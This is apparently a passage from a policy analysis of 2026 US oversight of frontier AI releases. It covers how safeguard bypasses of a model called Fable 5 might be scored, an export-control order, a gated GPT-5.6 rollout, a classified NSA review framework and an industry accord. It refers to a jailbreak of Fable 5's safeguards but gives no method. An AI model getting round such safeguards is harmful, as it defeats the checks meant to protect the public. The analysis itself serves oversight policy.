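The first criterion uses existing tools as its baseline, so the score for an unchanged bypass will fall as public models improve. But Anthropic's wording compares those tools with the *jailbroken model* (the model after someone has bypassed its safeguards), not with the result a researcher demonstrated. If applied strictly, the criterion would require the test on difficult tasks that was missing from the public record in June. The second criterion would also give testers a reason to find out how far a bypass extends. Anthropic did not propose an independent body to do the scoring, so a developer and a government could still score the same bypass differently.

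### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners the government had approved. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not "become the long-term default". *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a two-week gated rollout, and the public release followed on 9 July.

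| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| How they did so | Export-control order | Request |
| Reported reason | A bypass of its safeguards | Its advanced capabilities |
| Access in the meantime | None | A small group of approved partners |
| Public access | Restored on 1 July | Began on 9 July |

The reported reason for the GPT-5.6 request was the model's overall abilities, so OpenAI could not have answered it by showing that older models could do one simple task. To use public models in its defence, OpenAI would have had to compare them with GPT-5.6 on the most dangerous tasks GPT-5.6 could do. Its quoted objection was to the procedure.

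### The federal procedure since then

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump ordered a procedure for reviewing AI models with advanced cyber abilities. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how advanced a model's cyber abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests used for that decision are classified. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order contains no rule on whether the NSA should consider models that are already public.

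The section on these reviews does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model, but ten days later Lutnick used separate powers under export law to require one for Fable 5.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration decided not to publish it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review or even whether a company took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman did disclose that his company had submitted Astra. A records request later produced 132 pages, but the critic Gary Marcus judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

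Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites Politico's sources as saying that the reviews would cover only the top products of US developers and exempt cheaper ones. If that means the most capable models at any given time, the standard would rise as models improve, as the EU's does, and a model that needed a review in 2026 might not need one in 2028. The government would also learn little from these reviews about cheaper public models, which it would have to measure before it could judge an argument like Anthropic's. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that the administration largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework.

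De Mooy proposes that the government publish its thresholds while keeping its test methods classified. Export rules have long worked this way, for example by stating the encryption key length that triggers a control. Publishing an AI threshold could also show whether it stays fixed or rises as public models become more capable.

Later arrangements have dealt with other matters. In September six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises as voluntary safety policies, audits and outside evaluations. On 3 December officials and the companies set a timetable for carrying it out, which includes hiring an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Neither account mentions a rule for counting the capabilities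 of public models, though the confidential framework may contain one.

CAISI could supply the missing measurements, as it did for GLM-5.2 in July. But in August members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports, according to an Associated Press story carried by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The centre, which has since changed its name, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said it had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If its assessments stay private, a developer that repeats Anthropic's argument will again be the main public source for the comparison that its own release depends on.
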